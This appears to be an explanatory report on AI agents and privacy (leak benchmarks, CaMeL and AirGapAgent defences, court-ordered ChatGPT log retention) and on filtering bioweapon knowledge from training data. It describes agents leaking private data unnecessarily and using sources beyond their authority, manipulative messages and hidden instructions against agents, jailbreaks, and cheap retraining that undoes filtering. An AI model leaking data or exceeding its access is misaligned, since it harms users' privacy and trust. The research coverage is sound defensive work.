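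| Model | Facts revealed in a wrong setting | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o revealed the least, partly because it left out more than half of what the recipients needed. GPT-5 included almost as many necessary facts as Qwen with far fewer violations, so withholding private information doesn't always make a message less useful. But GPT-5 also wrote the labels, which may have inflated its score.

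Some of the violations would have embarrassed a real user. One message to a financial aid office included the date the sender's doctor had raised his dose of blood-pressure medicine, and another to an employer's benefits office included a divorce case number. The models often picked the right subject but shared too much about it. When GPT-5 wrote to the financial aid office, it included 82 per cent of the necessary financial facts, but over the five runs it also revealed 14 per cent of the financial facts it should have withheld.

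The violations also accumulated as GPT-5 did more tasks. It had revealed 0.1 per cent of the facts in a wrong setting after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. With five runs of each task, the figure reached 25.1 per cent. If a model has a probability *p* of revealing a fact each time, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent after five attempts and 33 per cent after 40. The highest figure overstates the risk of a single letter, because most people don't send the same letter five times, but it is a better guide to what may happen to someone who uses an assistant for years.

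Under stricter privacy instructions, GPT-5 committed fewer violations but also left out more of the necessary facts. Qwen models improved with size only up to a point. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness, which is encouraging because most leading models now do this.

In another test, the researchers kept the necessary facts the same and gradually added facts that did not belong in each letter. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while its letters stayed about as complete. This is good evidence for limiting what reaches the prompt, although the researchers knew which facts each letter required and a real assistant has to guess.

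A model can also become less discreet after a developer has tested it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how further training that seems harmless, such as training to make a model more helpful, can lead it to mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that relies on the model's judgement would have to repeat its privacy tests after every update.

### What agents write and what they read

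*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks on copies of a shopping site, the forum Reddit and the programming site GitLab. Each task came with a chat, email or document that mixed useful and private information. In one task, a programmer asked the agent to comment on a colleague's code using a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. The agent included the absence in the comment it posted.

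Without extra protection, the share of tasks in which an agent leaked private information ranged from about 10 per cent for one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46 per cent for one built on GPT-4o mini. Most leaks occurred when agents had to write something long. At least one of the tested agents leaked information in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. Models' answers about whether they should share something were a poor guide to what they did when working on a task.

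AgentDAM describes its subject as data minimisation, but it checks only what an agent writes out. An agent that read an entire document about a divorce and mentioned none of it would pass. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests what agents read. In many of its 1,182 cases, an agent can request either a few fields of a record or all of them, and the few are enough. For example, an agent that needs one of a patient's vital signs might also fetch the patient's national identity number and home address.

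All ten agents took in sensitive data they didn't need, in 7 per cent of cases for a small Llama model and 52 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents that completed more tasks also tended to take in more of this data, although every case had a way to finish the task without it. GPT-5.1 completed about as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 but took in unneeded data in only 21 per cent of cases.

Instructions to respect privacy prevented only a small part of this unnecessary reading. They worked much better in AgentDAM, where agents only had to leave private details out of what they wrote. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tasks. Still, an agent may reasonably treat fetching a whole record as harmless if it will use only one line.

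### Filtering before the model reads

Developers can also put a filter between the data and the agent. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o remove unnecessary private information from each document before an agent, also built on GPT-4o, received the document. They compared this filter with a check on the agent's output and with privacy instructions that included worked examples.

| Protection for GPT-4o | Tasks completed, out of 246 | Tasks with a leak |
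|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 89 |
| Filter before the agent reads | 105 | 35 |
| Check on what the agent writes | 102 | 36 |
| Privacy instructions with examples | 102 | 21 |

The researchers called the filter ineffective, which seems harsh, since it prevented about three-fifths of the leaks and reduced the number of completed tasks by seven. The instructions prevented more leaks and reduced the number by ten. In a second version of the test, in which the agents read web pages only as text, the filter reduced it by 11 and the instructions by nine, so neither method clearly interfered less with the agents' work. The agents completed fewer than half the tasks even without protection, and current agents are much more capable.

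A filter also helps when an outsider tries to extract data. Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues (2024) designed AirGapAgent, in which one model has access to the user's data and task, and passes on only what the task requires. A second model receives that information and communicates with outsiders. If a restaurant's booking system sends a message saying that it needs the customer's medical history in an emergency, the second model doesn't have it. In their test, an ordinary agent protected 94 per cent of the data, but only 45 per cent after one such manipulative message. AirGapAgent protected 97 per cent under the same attack.

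The filter itself has to read everything. If the assistant's company runs the filter on its own servers and logs what it reads, a thief or a court can still obtain the mailbox from the company. A filter on the user's phone avoids this, but a phone can run only a fairly small model, which may make more mistakes about what the task needs.

An agent may also still have access to the original accounts. According to *GapLeak* (2026), an agent that lacks information for its task may turn to more sensitive sources that it has no authority to use. An agent that can't log in to the mailbox can't search it for the missing information.

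Other researchers have looked for ways to sort memories in advance. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), earlier fixes treated memory as a flat list and left the model to work out what was relevant. The paper tests other arrangements, such as grouping memories by area of life. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking whether a memory may be shared with the audience before giving it to the model. Sorting helps least with facts that belong to several areas, such as an illness that a user must mention to her employer to explain an absence.

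### Recent agents under pressure

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It combined eight models with four kinds of agent software to make 12 agents, and gave each agent 936 office and personal tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate. The agent found a confidential background check and included details from it in a message to the hiring manager.

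The agents completed between 94 and 99 per cent of the tasks. Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code software, leaked protected information least often, in 32.5 per cent of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked it most often, in 94.4 per cent. Over five runs of each task, these figures rose to 46.0 and 98.2 per cent. The researchers had checked that the agents could complete the tasks without the protected information, so the leaks were unnecessary.

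These rates don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary use. The researchers worded the requests to draw out too much information, for example by asking for a briefing that would make sense on its own. They kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something, and they did not give the agents the privacy rules that applied. A company that gave its agents clear rules might see fewer leaks. But people also ask for self-contained briefings in ordinary use, and they rarely say what to leave out.

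Leak rates also depended on the software around the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks when the researchers ran it in OpenClaw, about 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code. A privacy test of a model on its own is therefore weak evidence about a product that uses it.

The agents protected obvious secrets best. On average they leaked 17 per cent of the credit card details and 29 per cent of the Social Security numbers, but 77 per cent of the booking details and 85 per cent of the personal preferences. A simple filter could search for card numbers but would have trouble recognising that a hotel booking reveals an affair. Bookings can also help identify an anonymous writer.

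*PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes an agent that considers, before it acts, who will receive the information and what they could infer from it. This step reduced privacy failures by 53 to 80 per cent, with a loss of usefulness that varied between models. Asking the user in doubtful cases helped further. But an agent that keeps asking is less useful, and its user may start to approve everything by reflex, as people do with cookie notices.

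### Blocking a flow whatever the model decides

All these methods rely on a model to judge what is private. Ordinary software can instead record where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, much as Meta's Policy Zones does inside the company.

Suppose a user asks her agent to arrange a meeting with a colleague, and her mailbox contains a letter from a clinic. The software labels the letter "user only", and anything the agent produces from it, including a summary, inherits the label. If a draft email to the colleague contains a sentence from the letter, the software blocks the email, whether the model made a mistake, misunderstood the request or followed an instruction that someone had hidden in another email.

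A language model mixes everything in its prompt, so once it has read the clinic's letter, anything it writes later might depend on that letter. Cautious software would have to label all of the model's output "user only", and the agent could then not send anything to anyone else.

One solution is to keep the model that plans the work away from the private text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) did this in a system called CaMeL. A model that is given only the user's request writes a short program, such as "find the free times, then email them to the colleague". A second model reads the emails but can't use any tools, and returns only the values the program needs. The software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each action against fixed rules. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents' resistance to hidden instructions, while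 an unprotected agent completed 84 per cent.

This guarantee is stronger than any that could come from a model's good judgement, and losing about one task in 12 seems reasonable in exchange for access to a mailbox. But someone has to write the rules, and the software will send the clinic's letter if the letter has no label or if a rule lets the agent send anything to any of the user's contacts. Some tasks also can't be planned in advance. An agent asked to "deal with whatever is urgent in my inbox" has to read the mail before it can plan what to do.

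### The ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* case

A court can override the controls inside an assistant. The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 the magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep them, even if users had deleted them because they regretted what they had written.

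OpenAI stored these chats separately and let only a small legal and security team see them. Its duty to keep new ones ended on 26 September 2025. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their chats, because there was nothing to preserve, but it did affect consumers who had relied on the delete button.

In November Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from a sample of 20 million chats and hand it over. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with the case. She refused to change the order in December, and a more senior judge upheld it in January 2026.

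The news organisations had a fair argument for seeing the logs, because they could not find out how ChatGPT used their articles without looking at its answers, and a sample containing only obvious copying would not have shown how common copying was. The court also restricted who could see the logs and what they could do with them. But someone who asked ChatGPT about a miscarriage in 2023 could hardly have expected lawyers in a copyright case to receive the conversation. Removing her name may not hide her identity either, since language models can identify some people from anonymised text.

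### The sale of Character.AI

Stored chats can also pass to a new owner when a company fails. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters and often treat them as friends, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported the following month that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The sale still needed the court's approval. Character.AI said that the service would continue and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

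The transfer benefits adult users somewhat by keeping the service running, since they would presumably lose their characters and conversations if it closed. But they confided in one company and may now have to trust another. The exception for minors protects them better than a promise by the buyer to use their chats responsibly, because the buyer doesn't receive the chats. The exception can still miss children who gave a false age when they signed up.

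Under American bankruptcy law, if a company told customers that it would not transfer their personal data, any sale of the data must fit that policy, or the court must appoint an independent ombudsman to advise on privacy before it rules on the sale. A company can largely avoid this requirement by reserving the right to transfer data in a sale.

### A new purpose with every request

People had not typed their messages for use in a lawsuit or a bankruptcy. Purpose limitation is hard to apply to agents even when nothing goes wrong, because users often connect their accounts before deciding what they want the agent to do.

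In one week, a user might ask an agent to arrange a meeting, dispute a phone bill and work out why her sister is angry with her. The last request may require reading years of private messages that the first two did not. A purpose broad enough to cover all three would allow almost anything, while a list of permitted tasks would make the agent refuse reasonable requests or keep asking her to agree to new terms.

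Kochar and colleagues propose judging necessity by the task the user has authorised, rather than by a purpose the company has written. The agent could collect only what that task needs and would have to delete it afterwards, unless the user chose otherwise or the law required the company to keep it. This would stop a company from treating the messages about the sister as material for "improving services".

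The proposal leaves the agent to work out what a task needs, and a request in ordinary language rarely makes that clear. The agent may have to search the mailbox before it can identify the relevant emails. Data from one task may also remain in the prompt when the next begins. A developer could reduce these problems by granting access for each request and withdrawing it afterwards, though the sister would still have no say.

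European lawmakers wrote the AI Act before agents became common. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes an AI system has clear limits and fairly stable risks when it goes into use. It also argues that the Act does not adequately protect personal data when an agent moves between someone's work and private life. The GDPR still applies to such an agent, but the problem of stating a purpose for using personal data arises again.

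### Preferences that travel with the data

Kochar and colleagues would also let users set preferences that software passes on with their data. They take the idea from Global Privacy Control, a signal that a web browser sends to tell sites not to sell or share a visitor's information. An agent's user could separately allow or refuse storage, profiling, training, advertising and review by employees. She could also decide which actions the agent may take without asking, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket.

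A study examined the documented settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026. Only six products let users refuse human review of their data, and only seven of the 29 to which the question applied let them refuse its use for analytics or product improvement. Companies stated the default for just 40 per cent of the settings and actions. "Temporary" chats also lasted longer than their name suggests: 24 hours at Perplexity, 72 hours for Google's Gemini and 30 days for Anthropic's Claude.

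The researchers built eight small demonstrations to test whether such preferences could work. In one, a user asked for help planning a trip to Japan. The software passed her preferences to every agent and blocked attempts to save the trip to her profile. She received the same itinerary as she would have without the preferences. The check ran in the tools' code, so the model could not override it.

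In another demonstration, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites. The publishers that honoured the user's preference stopped logging her requests, but the AI provider's own log hardly changed. In a third, software inferred facts about a user's health and finances from her web searches. Her preference prevented the system from saving those inferences, but not from making them.

A user can check whether an agent on her own computer has kept her data, but if the agent runs on a company's servers, she generally has to rely on what the company tells her. Legal exceptions apply in either case. The researchers note, for example, that OpenAI may keep deleted chats beyond its usual 30 days when the law requires it.

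## Leaving dangerous material out of training data

Limits on what assistants read and reveal protect the people in the data. AI developers face a similar choice over knowledge that people could use to harm anyone, such as how to make a biological weapon. They can leave it out of the training data, which is an acquisition rule for the model, or train on everything and limit what the model does with that knowledge.

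Developers usually limit the use of a model's dangerous knowledge through refusal training, which teaches the finished model to decline dangerous requests, and through classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Neither method removes the knowledge, so a user may still reach it with a "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get around the safeguards. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers have to retune both safeguards for every new model.

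A developer filters training data by scoring every document for danger and discarding those above a threshold before training starts. A jailbreak can't extract what the model never learned, but the model may still have learned dangerous material from documents the filter missed.

Companies publish little about their filters. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the data for its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who leads the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told the magazine that AI companies keep the details secret because of competition and copyright risks. Companies also differ in what they filter. The developers of Beam removed adult content and sensitive personal data from its training set but left filters for individual harms to future models, according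 to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed tests of filtering training data. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted to keep a model from learning facts related to biological threats.

The researchers had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms and passed more than 90 per cent of the documents without further checks. A small classifier could check the rest and restore harmless ones, such as ordinary biology texts. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the program had caught, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering used less than 1 per cent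 of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, with and without the filter. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard test, compared with 25 for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they had the model rate each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

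The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. This was more than ten times what models protected by the best methods applied after the original training could withstand.

But the filtered models could still use the material when someone gave it to them. In another test, the researchers asked the models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well.

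### Removing knowledge after training

A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one such method, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its processing of dangerous text but not of other text. The two methods worked about equally well before anyone tampered with the models.

Circuit breaking failed quickly under further training, even on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. A company that trained a model protected this way on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident. The same training did not affect the filtered models.

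Circuit breaking's one advantage over filtering was that it kept models from answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. Combining the two gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

Other experiments found unlearning fragile. Roland and colleagues tested a different method and found that the model recovered almost all of the targeted knowledge after further training. They concluded that the method had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

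### Documents the filter gets wrong

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on a test of related knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model's margin over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Its scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly.

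The unfiltered model was already close to guessing, so the experiment shows little about models that know the subject well. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that recent open models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 score about 79 to 83 per cent on the biology part of the same test, compared with about 50 per cent for the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can do well in testing but fail in use. They compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The most accurate one needed too much computation to run on the whole training set, so they tried it as a second check after a classifier that needed less. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons test than the model trained without a filter. The researchers suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial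 ones.

A harmless document may also contain a single dangerous sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject, and had no measurable effect on its knowledge of more distant subjects.

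Filtering did not make the models harder to control, either. After refusal training, the model trained with tokens removed declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and declined ordinary requests about as often. The model trained with whole documents removed often refused harmless requests as well.

These results depended on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added a few more errors, the filter became much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but the models then got worse at everything else.

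### Larger models

Two results from 2026 suggest that filtering matters more as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, and Roland and colleagues found the same for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues measured the gap in terms of computing power. In absolute terms, their larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, so a widening gap does not mean that a large filtered model is safe.

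A very large model might also learn a lot from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. In 2019 Radford and others found that GPT-2 had picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which is about the quality of training data rather than its dangers, found that large enough models extract useful information even from very noisy data. None of these filtering experiments used a model nearly as capable as today's best, so they can't show whether this problem outweighs the benefit of size.

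### Material the model can find or work out

Leaving dangerous material out of training data works only if the model can't get it another way. An agent may find it with a search, a user may paste it into the prompt, or the model may infer it from harmless facts.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that when a search tool can find dangerous material, a person could use the same tool, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable for a single fact but weaker for an agent that can read hundreds of technical papers, reconcile them and explain the result to a novice. Filtering therefore protects less against the agents that would be most useful to an attacker.

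Leaving dangerous material out of training data still makes misuse easier to detect if the developer runs the agent. The agent has to fetch the missing material, and the developer can block the page or filter the text before the agent reads it, as some assistants do with private documents. Rathi and Radford also expect that a filtered model will need to write out a lot of reasoning about an unfamiliar subject, which would give classifiers more to examine than a short answer from memory.

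It is harder to stop a model from working out dangerous information that was left out of its training data, because language models can combine separate pieces of their training data into general knowledge that no single document contains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter. A developer could respond by removing more of the underlying science, but the model would then lose its usefulness to scientists.

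A model's ability to use supplied documents can also help legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous subjects out of its model's training data and connect the model to a database on those subjects only for people the company trusts.

Roland and colleagues propose storing knowledge of each sensitive subject in a removable part of the model. When the model trains on virology, for example, most of the changes go into its virology module. A vetted laboratory would get the model with that module, and everyone else would get it without. With four such modules, one training run gives 16 versions, whereas filtering would require 16 runs. The method also worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used it in its products and is not sure it ever will.

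### Models with published weights

Filtering training data matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can leave out the classifiers and undo refusal training with a few hundred steps of further training. EleutherAI's study summary, *Deep Ignorance*, notes that refusals and input filters have a plausible chance of working only when people use a model through an interface the developer monitors. Downloaders can't switch off data filtering, because it happens before the model is trained.

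An attacker can still teach the model the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 could run more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text, but collecting that text might cost far more. The set of harmless substitute questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make.

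Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. When they left viral proteins out of the training data, the models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting other proteins. Training on the missing data restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Most of the relevant data was already public and free.

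This weakens one argument for publishing such models. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why releasing weights is safe. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

### Hazard levels for biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels of control, based on how much a dataset could help a model learn to design more dangerous viruses. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 requires managed access with logs, level 2 adds checks on users' identities, level 3 requires approval of the planned use, and level 4 requires screening in advance.

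Scientists would work with data at the top two levels in secure computing environments. They would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and someone would check the results before releasing them. Researchers in England already analyse health records this way. If a scientist trained a model on highly hazardous data there, the environment should prevent her from taking the weights away. The proposal limits both who can acquire the data and what they can do with it.

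An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. Bloomfield and colleagues included these rights because committees that control access to genetic data in the United States can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

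The restrictions would cover only newly created data, so they would not have prevented the cheap retraining that Maiwald and colleagues carried out with public data. They could, however, keep attackers from obtaining later and more revealing measurements. Other countries would need similar rules, since a dataset published in one country is available in all of them.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the AI tools themselves, with checks on who may use them.

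### Objections from researchers

The main objection is the harm to science. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that restricting "large swaths of data" is more likely to hinder research and is impractical, because models depend on the data. Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict much less, but the data they would restrict is also useful for defence, since vaccine designers need to know how a virus evades immunity.

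Officials could also put data at the wrong level. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability to acquire it, but they admit that some models already make useful predictions from simpler data. If models generalise well enough, the levels will need revision. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving out certain virus families mostly affected predictions about those families, which gives the assumption some support.

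Mistakes would do the most harm at the start of an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the virus's genome on 10 January 2020 and vaccine makers were using early research data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the proposed system, much of that data might have been classed as level 3 or 4, and a panel would have had to decide whether to release it before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.
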